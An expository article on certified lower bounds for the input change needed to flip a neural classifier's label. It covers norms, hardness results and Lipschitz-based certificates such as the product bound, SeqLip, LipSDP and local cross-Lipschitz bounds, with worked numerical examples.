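# Certified lower bounds on the input change needed to flip a classifier's decision

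## The smallest change that flips a classifier's label

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as by assigning a digit to a scanned image or marking an email as spam. Neural networks now do much of this work, but like older kinds of classifier, they can give an input a different label after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of the problem to two groups that discovered it independently around 2013, one working on support vector machines and the other on deep image classifiers.

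An attack searches for small input changes that flip a classifier's label. When it succeeds, the change it finds is an upper bound on the size of the smallest one. A certificate gives a lower bound, because it is a proof that no change below a certain size flips the label. Researchers want such proofs because defences tested only against attacks have a poor record. Brau and colleagues describe a pattern in which someone proposes a defence and shows that it withstands the known attacks, and then a stronger or just better-tuned attack weakens it. Most of the known proofs work by limiting how fast the classifier's output can change as its input changes, a limit called a Lipschitz bound.

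### Scores, margins and norms

An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, so $d = 784$. The classifier computes a score $f_j(x)$ for every class $j$, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label, $c$. The margin is the highest score minus the second-highest, so scores of 7, 5 and 1 give a margin of 2.

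To speak of a "small" change $\delta$ one needs a measure of size, and there are several. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the coordinates, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. All three belong to one family,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

with ℓ∞ as the limit for large $p$. The choice matters a good deal. Changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.1 is a change of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1, whereas changing one pixel by 0.5 has size 0.5 in all three. An attacker on an ℓ∞ budget therefore tends to alter every pixel a little, and one on an ℓ1 budget alters a few pixels a lot. Under ℓ2 the changes spread out but stay fairly local.

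Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, write the search for the smallest label-changing alteration as an optimization problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad \max_{j\neq c} f_j(x+\delta)\ \ge\ f_c(x+\delta) \quad\text{and}\quad x+\delta\in C.$$

The problem is to find the shortest $\delta$ that makes some other class score at least as high as the original winner while keeping the altered input in $C$, the set of permitted inputs (for an image, all brightnesses between 0 and 1). The size of this $\delta$ is the minimal perturbation. Because the condition allows a tie, the minimal perturbation is the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the top two scores are equal, and moving slightly past that boundary changes the label.

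### The exact answer for a linear classifier

For one kind of classifier anybody can solve this problem with pencil and paper. A linear classifier computes each score as a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant, $f_j(x) = \langle w_j, x\rangle + b_j$. Ignore the set $C$ for the moment and compare the winner $c$ with one rival $j$. Write $m$ for the difference between their scores at $x$, and $w = w_c - w_j$ for the difference between their weights. After a change $\delta$ the score difference is

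$$m + \langle w, \delta\rangle,$$

so the rival catches up exactly when $\langle w,\delta\rangle \le -m$.

It remains to ask how far a change of a given size can push that product. Hölder's inequality supplies the limit: $|\langle w,\delta\rangle| \le \|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The norm with exponent $q$ is the dual of the norm with exponent $p$, and it measures the largest value that $\langle w,\delta\rangle$ can reach when $\delta$ has size 1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other. Any change that flips the label must then satisfy

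$$\|\delta\|_p \ \ge\ \frac{m}{\|w\|_q}.$$

This lower bound is exact because some $\delta$ turns Hölder's inequality into an equality. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) give its direction for a linear classifier in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. Each coordinate moves against the sign of its weight, by an amount proportional to $|w_i|^{q-1}$. For ℓ2, the change points directly opposite the weight vector. For ℓ∞, every coordinate moves by the same amount, and in the limiting case of ℓ1, the whole change goes into the coordinate with the largest weight.

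Take a weight difference of (3, 4) and a margin of 2.

| Size of the change in | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Minimal perturbation | A change that attains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | (−0.24, −0.32) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | (−2/7, −2/7) |
| ℓ1 | larger of 3 and 4 = 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |

Each of the three changes lowers the score difference by exactly 2. The three values describe the same classifier at the same input, so 0.5 does not indicate more robustness than 2/7.

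With more than two classes, the distance to the nearest decision boundary is the smallest ratio of score gap to weight-difference length over all the other classes. The class with the second-highest score may not give the smallest ratio. Suppose its score is 2 below the top score and its weight difference has ℓ2 length 5, which puts its boundary 2/5 = 0.4 away. A third class with a score 3 below the top and a weight difference of length 10 has a closer boundary, at 3/10 = 0.3.

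Restoring the set $C$ never reduces the change needed to flip the label. Suppose the score difference is $3x_1 + 4x_2 + 1.3$ and the input is (0.1, 0.1), which again gives a margin of 2. If both coordinates must stay between 0 and 1, the difference never falls below 1.3, so no permitted change flips the label. The lower bound of 0.4 still holds, but it is very loose.

### Why the problem is hard for a neural network

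A neural network alternates linear maps with a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For each pattern of ReLUs that are on (positive input) and off, the network is a linear classifier within the region of inputs that produce that pattern, so the formula above applies there. But there can be too many regions to check one by one. A network with 72 ReLUs, which is tiny by modern standards, has $2^{72}$ on-off patterns, about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$, although many of them correspond to no input. The optimization problem is also non-convex, so a search that only takes improving steps can stop at a flip that is the shortest nearby but not the shortest overall.

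*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) extends a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues, proving that it is NP-complete to decide whether any change within a given distance flips a ReLU classifier's label. The proof builds a network that computes a logical formula, so finding a flip amounts to finding an assignment that makes the formula true, and nobody knows a fast general method for doing that. Proving that no flip exists is coNP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed flip by running the classifier once, but a claim that none exists covers every input within that distance.

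The smallest change is also hard to approximate. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of $0.99\ln n$ of the smallest ℓ1 change that flips the label, where $n$ is the number of neurons. For the general verification problem, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) found in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that the naive method of enumerating the network's linear regions is essentially the best possible, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve logical satisfiability problems.

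All of these are worst-case results. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose the networks in their proof without considering whether training would ever produce them. The problem may be easy for a particular network and input. The theorems rule out a fast method with a good guarantee for every network, so in practice researchers settle for bounds.

### Bounds from above and from below

Call the size of a flip that an attack has found the attack radius, and a proven lower bound on the minimal perturbation the certified radius. For any input,

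certified radius ≤ minimal perturbation ≤ attack radius.

A failed attack does not prove that no label-flipping change exists, since a better search might have found one. A small certified radius is also inconclusive, because the classifier may be fragile or the proof may be loose. The tightness ratio is the certified radius divided by the attack radius. A ratio of 1 gives the exact size of the smallest change that flips the label, while a ratio of 0.2 only narrows it to a range whose ends differ by a factor of five.

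Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how much a good attack overestimates the smallest change that flips a label. They trained a small MNIST network with 24 neurons in each layer, took ten images, and for each of the nine wrong labels searched for the nearest image that would receive it. Starting with the interval from zero to the distance the attack found, they repeatedly used an exact solver, Reluplex, to check whether a flip existed within the midpoint distance, halving the interval each time. In ℓ∞, the solver finished 38 of the 90 searches. On those, the attack overestimated the minimum distance by about 12% on average, but in many instances the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower because the attack had stopped at a local minimum. Combining attacks reduces the error. Marro and Lombardi pooled seven attacks on small MNIST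 and CIFAR-10 networks (CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs) and overestimated the true distance by only 2% to 5% on average.

Certificates have often been much further from the true minimum. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), the certified radii for ten MNIST images were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack radii on networks without certificate-oriented training, a tightness ratio between 0.2 and 0.67. Together with the attack results, this suggests that on small networks most of the gap between the two radii comes from loose certificates. The same conclusion is a guess for networks too large for an exact solver.

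A certifier is *sound* if it never issues a false certificate. A verifier takes an input and a distance and checks whether any change within that distance flips the label. It is *complete* if it always returns either a proof that no such change exists or a counterexample; an incomplete verifier may return "unknown". Reluplex is both sound and complete, but slow. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) extended complete verification to networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, though the worst case remains slow. A sound certifier can still give *vacuous* bounds, which are true but too small to exclude any change of interest, such as a radius of zero for every input.

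Researchers evaluate a whole classifier by fixing a size $\varepsilon$ and reporting the certified robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that are correctly classified and have a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly and a certifier proves a radius of 0.5 for 60 of those 90, the certified robust accuracy at 0.5 is 60%. If an attack flips 20 of the 90 within the same distance, the true robust accuracy is between 60% and 70%.

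The requirement that the label be correct is necessary because a certificate proves only that the label is stable. If a classifier mistakes an image of a 7 for a 1 and the certified radius is 0.5, it will also label every image within 0.5 of that one as a 1. Brau and colleagues observe that certifying correctness would require some access to the true label at the time of classification, which no current method has. Researchers disagree about how much stability alone is worth.

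### The Lipschitz constant

A large margin alone is not evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary network, ResNet-56, around one CIFAR-10 image. It falls from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, an average drop of nearly 150 per unit of distance. Converting a margin into a certified radius requires an upper bound on this rate.

The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

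$$|g(x) - g(y)| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y,$$

in other words the largest ratio of output change to input change. Consider an input with a single coordinate and let the winner's lead over its only rival be $g(x) = 2 - 3\max(0,\,x-1)$. The lead is 2 everywhere up to $x = 1$, then falls by 3 for each unit, and reaches zero at $x = 5/3$. Between $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ the output changes by 3 while the input changes by 1, and no pair of points does worse, so the global Lipschitz constant is 3. On the stretch from −1 to 1, where the function is flat, the local constant is 0.

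Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, picture the constant as a double cone. The cone lies between two lines with slopes 3 and −3 that cross at the point of the graph above $x = 0$. The graph must stay inside the cone, so the lead cannot reach zero before a distance of 2/3, the margin divided by the constant. The true distance is larger, 5/3, because the cone allows for the steepest descent from the start and here the descent begins late.

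The Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function on a convex domain is the largest size of its gradient, measured in the dual of the input norm. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) set out the ℓ2 case in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The label depends only on how scores compare, so the relevant constant is the cross-Lipschitz constant, which is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two classes' scores. If that difference is linear, its gradient $w$ is the same everywhere, so the constant is $\|w\|_q$ and the cone bound is exact.

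Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is also hard. Froese and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, and that approximating the constant is NP-hard for networks with three or more layers. According to *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio below 22/21 even for deep ReLU networks that take a single number as input, unless P = NP. A certificate can use an overestimate instead of the exact constant, because this makes the certified radius smaller but still valid. An underestimate can make the radius too large.

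## From 2013: One Lipschitz constant for the whole network

The easiest way to get an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is to bound each layer separately and multiply the results. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took the first step for AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers (which slide small filters across the image) followed by three fully connected ones (in which every neuron receives the whole input). Their bounds on how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the fully connected ones. The product of these eight numbers is about 793,000, without counting the network's normalization layers. Balan, in *Machine Learning and Harmonic Analysis*, quotes 20 for the first layer and 7.3 for the fourth, and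 substituting those values would raise the product to about 5.6 million.

Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, because it is only an upper limit and the network may never amplify a change in the input by that much.

### The product bound

Why may one multiply? Suppose an input passes through a layer $h$ with constant $L_h$ and then a layer $g$ with constant $L_g$. For any two inputs $x$ and $y$,

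$$\|g(h(x)) - g(h(y))\| \ \le\ L_g\,\|h(x)-h(y)\| \ \le\ L_g L_h\,\|x-y\|.$$

The first step applies the definition of $L_g$ to the points $h(x)$ and $h(y)$, and the second applies the definition of $L_h$ to $x$ and $y$. The same argument applies to each additional layer.

In a linear layer $Wx+b$ the constant $b$ cancels when one output is subtracted from another, which leaves $W(x-y)$. The layer's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is therefore the spectral norm $\|W\|$, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. For a plain network with $K$ linear layers and ReLUs between them,

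$$L \ \le\ \|W_K\|\cdots\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|.$$

A convolution is also a linear map, but its matrix $W$ is often too large to write down. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) estimates the norm of $W$ with the power method, which starts from a random vector and repeatedly applies $W$, applies its transpose and rescales the result. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. Standard deep-learning software can do both multiplications without storing the matrix. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so a strict certificate must allow for the remaining error. The paper also extends the product bound to networks with branches. When the outputs of two branches are added, their constants add too, so a residual block, which outputs $x + g(x)$, has a constant of at most $1 + L_g$.

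Small errors in the constants of individual layers multiply across the network. Scaman and Virmaux treated the sigmoid, an older alternative to the ReLU, as having a constant of 1, but Luo and colleagues show that the exact value is 1/4. Certificates computed with the larger value are still valid, but in a network with ten sigmoid layers it inflates the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant by a factor of $4^{10}$, about a million.

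Some layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. In an attention layer, the main component of the transformers used for language, the weights that multiply the input depend partly on that same input. Brau and colleagues explain that the layer's slope therefore has no upper limit, so the product bound gives no certificate for a standard transformer.

### From the constant to a certified radius

Let $F(x)$ be the vector of all the scores, and let $L$ be an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, with the same ℓp norm for inputs and scores. The lead of the winner $c$ over a rival $j$ is $\langle e_c - e_j, F(x)\rangle$, where $e_c$ has a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. By Hölder's inequality, a change $\delta$ in the input can reduce this lead by at most

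$$\|e_c - e_j\|_q\ \|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|_p \ \le\ 2^{1/q}\,L\,\|\delta\|_p.$$

The factor $2^{1/q}$ is the dual norm of a vector whose only nonzero entries are 1 and −1. If the margin is $m$, no rival can overtake the winner as long as

$$\|\delta\|_p \ <\ \frac{m}{2^{1/q}\,L}.$$

The denominator is $\sqrt2\,L$ for ℓ2, $2L$ for ℓ∞, and $L$ for ℓ1. It is the most that the gap between the winner's score and the rival's can shrink per unit of input change. Under ℓ∞, the winner's score can fall by $L$ while the rival's rises by $L$. Under ℓ1, the two movements together cannot exceed $L$. Under ℓ2, the worst case is a fall of $L/\sqrt2$ and an equal rise, which add up to $\sqrt2\,L$.

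*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) proves the ℓ2 case geometrically. The score vectors for which class $c$ wins form a region with flat sides, one for each possible tie. With scores of 7, 5 and 1, the nearest tie is at (6, 6, 1), a distance of √2 away. If $L = 10$, the input must move at least $\sqrt2/10 \approx 0.14$ to reach a tie, which matches the formula for a margin of 2.

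With AlexNet's Lipschitz bound of 793,000 and a generous margin of 10, the certified radius is about 0.000009. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, changing one colour value of one pixel by a single step changes the input by 0.004, more than 400 times the radius, so the certificate is true but vacuous. Converting an ℓ2 radius into an ℓ∞ radius divides it by a further $\sqrt d$, which is 28 for an MNIST image.

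### A separate constant for each pair of classes

A network's Lipschitz constant includes changes that move all the scores equally, which have no effect on the label. Suppose the last layer computes two scores with weight vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). Its spectral norm is √200 ≈ 14.1, and multiplying by √2 gives a denominator of 20. But the first weight is the same in both vectors, so it doesn't affect the gap between the scores. The difference between the vectors is (0, 2), so the gap changes by at most 2 per unit of movement in the layer's input. Bounding the gap directly therefore gives a certified radius ten times larger.

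The general form uses the cross-Lipschitz constant $L_{cj}$ of the score difference $F_c - F_j$, one for each pair of classes:

$$\text{certified radius} \;=\; \min_{j\neq c}\ \frac{F_c(x)-F_j(x)}{L_{cj}}.$$

As with a linear classifier, the minimum is over all rival classes, not only the runner-up. In ℓ2, the Hölder argument above gives $L_{cj} \le \sqrt2\,L$, so with exact constants the pairwise certificate is at least as large as the single-constant one.

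It also takes almost no extra computation with the product bound. Only the last norm $\|W_K\|$ changes, to $\|w_c - w_j\|$, the length of the difference between two rows. There are 45 such pairs for ten classes and 499,500 for a thousand, but each needs only a subtraction and a length. However, this improves only the last layer's factor, and the looseness from the earlier layers remains.

### Why the product is loose

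Consider two layers with the matrices

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}10 & 0\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}0.1 & 0\\ 0 & 10\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each has spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100. But $A$ stretches the first coordinate and shrinks the second, and $B$ reverses both changes, so $BA$ is the identity, with norm 1. Repeating the pair $k$ times still gives the identity, but the bound grows to $100^k$. With ten layers, the bound is ten billion times too large, and the certified radius is too small by the same factor. Adding ReLUs between the layers leaves the true constant at 1, because with positive diagonal weights the whole chain only sets negative coordinates to zero.

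The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants would be exact if the direction each layer stretches most came out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives two reasons why this doesn't happen in trained networks. A layer may be unable to produce the direction that the next layer stretches most, and ReLUs and pooling (which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values) tend to bring points closer together.

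Scaman and Virmaux estimated how much the misalignment might inflate the product bound. If the layers are wide and each stretches one random direction far more than all the others, then each ReLU layer can pass on only about $1/\pi$ of the stretching. A network with five linear layers has four ReLU layers between them, so the product bound is too large by a factor of about $\pi^4 \approx 97$. A trained network's layers are neither random nor dominated by a single direction, and Scaman and Virmaux regarded this factor as the largest improvement one could hope for from correcting the alignment.

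### The exact constant and SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux gave a short proof that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer. Their proof uses a network whose one output is the sum of its ReLUs, so the gradient is the sum of the weight vectors of the ReLUs that are on. If the weight vectors of all the ReLUs are linearly independent, every pattern of on and off ReLUs occurs for some input. The Lipschitz constant is then the length of the longest vector that can be made by summing a subset of the weight vectors, and finding that subset is a known NP-hard problem (maximizing a convex quadratic function over a hypercube).

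Their estimate, SeqLip, accounts for the alignment between neighbouring layers one ReLU layer at a time. It treats every ReLU as a switch that can be set anywhere between 0 and 1, even if no input would produce that setting. It then splits each interior weight matrix into two square-root factors, assigns one to the ReLU layer before the matrix and the other to the one after, and finds the switch settings that maximize the stretching around each ReLU layer. The product of these maxima is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. On the chain of diagonal matrices above, SeqLip gives 1 for a single pair and 10 for any longer chain, whereas the product bound grows a hundredfold with each pair.

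With up to about 20 neurons in a layer, a program can try every on-off setting (about a million for 20 neurons). For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux used a greedy search, and for the largest networks they also kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer (the stretching factors along its main directions). A greedy search may miss the maximum, so its result may be lower than the true Lipschitz constant and is not a guaranteed bound. The error was at most 1% wherever they could compute the optimum, but this does not prove that it stays small for larger networks.

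| Network | Product bound | SeqLip | Reduction | Largest slope found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, 20 neurons each, 2 inputs | 33.0 | 21.5 | 1.5× | 6.56 |
| 10 layers, 20 neurons each, 2 inputs | 19,248 | 2,463 | 7.8× | 17.1 |
| 10-layer convolutional network, MNIST | 4.5 million | 820,000 (greedy) | 5.4× | 107.8 |
| AlexNet | 36.2 million | 5.45 million (greedy) | 6.6× | – |

The rows with two inputs are the most informative because a fine grid search in two dimensions comes close to the true constant. For the ten-layer network, the product bound is more than 1,100 times too large, and SeqLip is still 144 times too large. In the MNIST row, the searched value is probably too low, as Scaman and Virmaux acknowledge, so the size of the gap there is uncertain. Their AlexNet figure differs from the 793,000 above because they used different trained weights. Reducing the bound by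 a factor of six or seven enlarges a certified radius by the same factor, which helps little when the radius is hundreds of times too small.

### LipSDP

Fazlyab and colleagues took a different route, bounding all the layers together. When the input to a ReLU changes by $\Delta u$, its output changes by some amount $\Delta v$ between 0 and $\Delta u$, so

$$\Delta v\,(\Delta u - \Delta v)\ \ge\ 0.$$

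Their method, LipSDP, forgets everything about the ReLU except this inequality. For a network with one hidden layer, $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x + b)$, the hidden neurons' inputs change by $\Delta u = W_1\Delta x$ and the output changes by $W_2\Delta v$. Give each hidden neuron $i$ a weight $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and look for a number $\rho$ such that, for all $\Delta x$ and $\Delta v$,

$$\rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|W_2\Delta v\|^2 \ \ge\ 2\sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta v_i(\Delta u_i - \Delta v_i).$$

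For changes the network can make, the right-hand side is never negative, so the left-hand side cannot be negative either. The output therefore changes by at most $\sqrt\rho$ times the input change. The inequality holds exactly when a certain matrix, whose entries depend linearly on $\rho$ and the weights, has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the smallest $\rho$ is then a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem that standard solvers can take to its global minimum.

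The diagonal pair shows what the weights do. The first layer multiplies a given coordinate by $a$, and the second multiplies it by $b$. With $\lambda = b^2$ and $\rho = a^2b^2$, the left-hand side minus the right-hand side is $b^2(a\,\Delta x - \Delta v)^2$, which is never negative, so the inequality holds. Since $ab = 1$ in both coordinates, LipSDP returns the exact constant of 1, while the product bound returns 100.

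This answer requires a separate weight for every neuron, here 0.01 and 100. Fazlyab and colleagues call this variant LipSDP-Neuron. They also propose LipSDP-Layer, which takes less computation and uses one weight for all the neurons in a layer. On the diagonal pair, the best shared weight gives a bound of about 50, so most of the gain is lost.

Their most elaborate variant, LipSDP-Network, adds constraints that couple pairs of neurons, and they reported it as the most accurate of the three. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) shows by counterexample that this variant is unsound and restates the theorem without the couplings. The coupling constraint assumes that equal input changes produce equal output changes. This is false for two ReLUs whose inputs both rise by 1, one from −1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1, because the first output stays at 0 and the second rises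 by 1. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer do not use these constraints, and later work such as *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses the uncoupled form for this reason.

On MNIST networks with five hidden layers and over 97% test accuracy, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip. Fazlyab and colleagues also say that the bounds almost coincide with the true constant, because they lie close to $\|W_K\cdots W_1\|$, the norm of the product of the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower bound on the constant. This norm can exceed the true constant. For example, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ outputs $x$ and has a constant of 1, but its weight matrices multiply to 2. LipSDP can never give a bound below this norm, since its inequality also holds if every ReLU is always on. So the MNIST result shows that LipSDP-Neuron's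 bounds were close to the lowest that LipSDP could give, and the true constants could be lower.

The drawback is computing time. LipSDP-Neuron took 82 seconds on a network with one hidden layer of 1,500 neurons and 735 seconds with 3,000 neurons, about nine times as long for twice the size. The largest network Fazlyab and colleagues tried had 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each, 50,000 in all, and LipSDP-Neuron finished it in about 12 minutes. To make this feasible, they split the network into five-layer pieces, bounded each piece and multiplied the results, which reintroduces the looseness of the product bound at every split.

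### Faster successors

Most later work tries to reduce the computation needed to solve the semidefinite program without splitting the network. In the program's large matrix, each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so the nonzero blocks lie on the diagonal or right beside it. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) exploits this sparsity to speed up the solution by restricting the weights to a narrow band around the diagonal. If the band is wide enough to couple neurons, the counterexample to LipSDP-Network seems to apply here too.

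*ECLipsE* (2024) replaces the one large condition with a chain of small conditions, each about the size of a single layer. Write $\Lambda_i$ for the diagonal matrix of the weights in hidden layer $i$ (divided by $\rho$), start with $X_0 = I$, and compute

$$X_i = 2\Lambda_i - \Lambda_i W_i X_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^\top \Lambda_i$$

for each hidden layer in turn. If every $X_i$ has only positive eigenvalues, the square root of $\|W_K X_{K-1}^{-1} W_K^\top\|$ is a valid Lipschitz bound. This decomposition loses nothing. The loss comes from having to choose each layer's weights before seeing the later layers.

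A quick choice is to give every neuron in layer $i$ the weight $1/s_i$, where $s_i = \|W_iX_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^\top\|$. The smallest eigenvalue of $X_i$ is then $1/s_i$. Keeping only that eigenvalue at each step gives the ordinary product of spectral norms, and keeping the whole matrix gives a bound at least as tight. On the diagonal pair, this shortcut gives about 71, compared with 100 for the product, 50 for the best shared weight and 1 for separate weights. Trained networks show the same trade-off between speed and tightness. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that ECLipsE-Fast typically gives looser bounds than ECLipsE.

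*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives explicit formulas that need no semidefinite solver and often yield tighter bounds than ECLipsE-Fast. A more recent method, EP-LipSDP, turns LipSDP's semidefinite program into an optimization over eigenvalues with the same optimal bound.

None of this has brought the method close to the scale of the product bound. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) uses both the structure of convolutions and the layer-by-layer split, and its timing tests on fully connected networks go up to 64 layers and a width of 64. By comparison, AlexNet has about 650,000 neurons. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) reports that no known acceleration works well for networks that are both deep and wide. A year later, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds* still describes LipSDP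 methods in general as much less scalable than multiplying norms.

A better estimate also does not make the network less steep. Brau and colleagues point out that ordinary training does nothing to move the decision boundary away from the data, so even a precise constant may yield small certificates. One response is to design the layers so that the product of their norms is tight. Another is to stop using a single constant for all inputs, because the network may be steepest far from any real data. In Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network with two inputs, the steepest slope at the data points was 10.0, while the grid search found a slope of 17.1 elsewhere.

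## 2017: A bound computed for each input

Hein and Andriushchenko replaced the single global Lipschitz constant with a separate one for a ball around each input. They argued that an ideal robust classifier's scores would barely vary within each class and would change abruptly between classes. Those abrupt changes would make the global Lipschitz constant very large, so a bound based on it would be very small even for an input deep inside a class.

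They combined this idea with the pairwise constants of the previous section. The local cross-Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope of the gap between two scores within distance $R$ of the input:

$$L_{cj}(x,R) \;=\; \max_{\|y-x\|_p\le R}\ \|\nabla f_c(y)-\nabla f_j(y)\|_q .$$

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 2.1 of the paper applies to any classifier whose scores are continuously differentiable, meaning that their slopes change without jumps. It gives the certified radius

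$$\alpha \;=\; \max_{R>0}\ \min\Big\{\,R,\ \ \min_{j\neq c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{L_{cj}(x,R)}\Big\},$$

and no change smaller than $\alpha$ alters the label.

To prove it, pick one rival $j$ and write $g = f_c - f_j$ for the winner's lead. Walk in a straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ and add up the slope along the way:

$$g(x+\delta) \;=\; g(x) + \int_0^1 \langle \nabla g(x+t\delta),\,\delta\rangle\,dt .$$

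By Hölder's inequality the product inside the integral is never below $-\|\nabla g(x+t\delta)\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p$, which gives

$$g(x+\delta) \;\ge\; g(x) - \|\delta\|_p\int_0^1 \|\nabla g(x+t\delta)\|_q\,dt .$$

The remaining integral is the average steepness along the line. It depends on $\delta$, and a certificate has to cover every $\delta$ at once. So fix a radius $R$ and replace the average with the maximum over the ball, $L_{cj}(x,R)$. If $\|\delta\|_p \le R$, the whole line lies inside the ball, and

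$$g(x+\delta) \;\ge\; g(x) - L_{cj}(x,R)\,\|\delta\|_p .$$

The lead therefore stays positive as long as $\|\delta\|_p$ is below $g(x)/L_{cj}(x,R)$ and no larger than $R$. The smaller of these two limits is a valid radius for one rival, and the minimum over rivals is valid for all of them. Since the argument works for every $R$, one may choose the $R$ that gives the largest radius.

Finding that $R$ is easy once the local constant is known. Increasing $R$ enlarges the ball, which never lowers the constant, so the quotient falls or stays the same. The best $R$ is where the two limits, the quotient and $R$ itself, cross, and Hein and Andriushchenko find it by binary search. With exact constants, the result is never worse than the global certificate, because setting $R$ to the global certified radius gives that same radius.

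For a linear classifier, the theorem again gives the exact distance $m/\|w\|_q$. For images, we can take the maximum over only the part of the ball where all brightnesses are between 0 and 1, because every point on the line between two such images is also such an image.

Weng and colleagues later found a shorter proof. They start from the Lipschitz property, which directly limits how far the lead can fall, and obtain the 2017 theorem as a corollary. They do not need the integral or Hölder's inequality because they cite a standard lemma that equates the Lipschitz constant with the largest gradient.

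### A worked example

Take two coordinates and let the winner's lead over its only rival be

$$g(x) = \max(x_1,0) - 3\max(x_2-2,\,0).$$

Where $x_1$ is positive and $x_2$ is above 2, the gradient is $(1,-3)$. Its length, $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.16$, is the global constant. Where $x_2$ is below 2, the gradient is $(1,0)$ or zero.

At the point (1, 0) the lead is 1, so the global constant gives a certified bound of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.316$. But any ball centered there with a radius below 2 misses the steep region, so the constant inside the ball is 1. With $R = 1.5$, the bound is therefore $\min(1.5, 1/1) = 1$. This bound is exact, since the scores tie when $x_1$ falls to 0.

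| Point | Lead | Radius from the global constant | Radius from the local constant | True distance to a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.316 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 1.58 | 2.0 | 3.48 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.316 |

The point (5, 0) shows why the theorem caps the radius at $R$. With $R = 1$, the local constant is 1 and the quotient is 5. Without the cap, the certified radius would be 5, even though a change of length 3.48 already produces a tie at (3.9, 3.3). The slope inside a ball of radius 1 does not bound the slope outside it. With the cap, the best certified radius is 2, the distance at which the ball reaches the steep region. This radius is valid but loose, because the bound for a larger ball applies the steep slope to the entire path, including the part where the function changes slowly.

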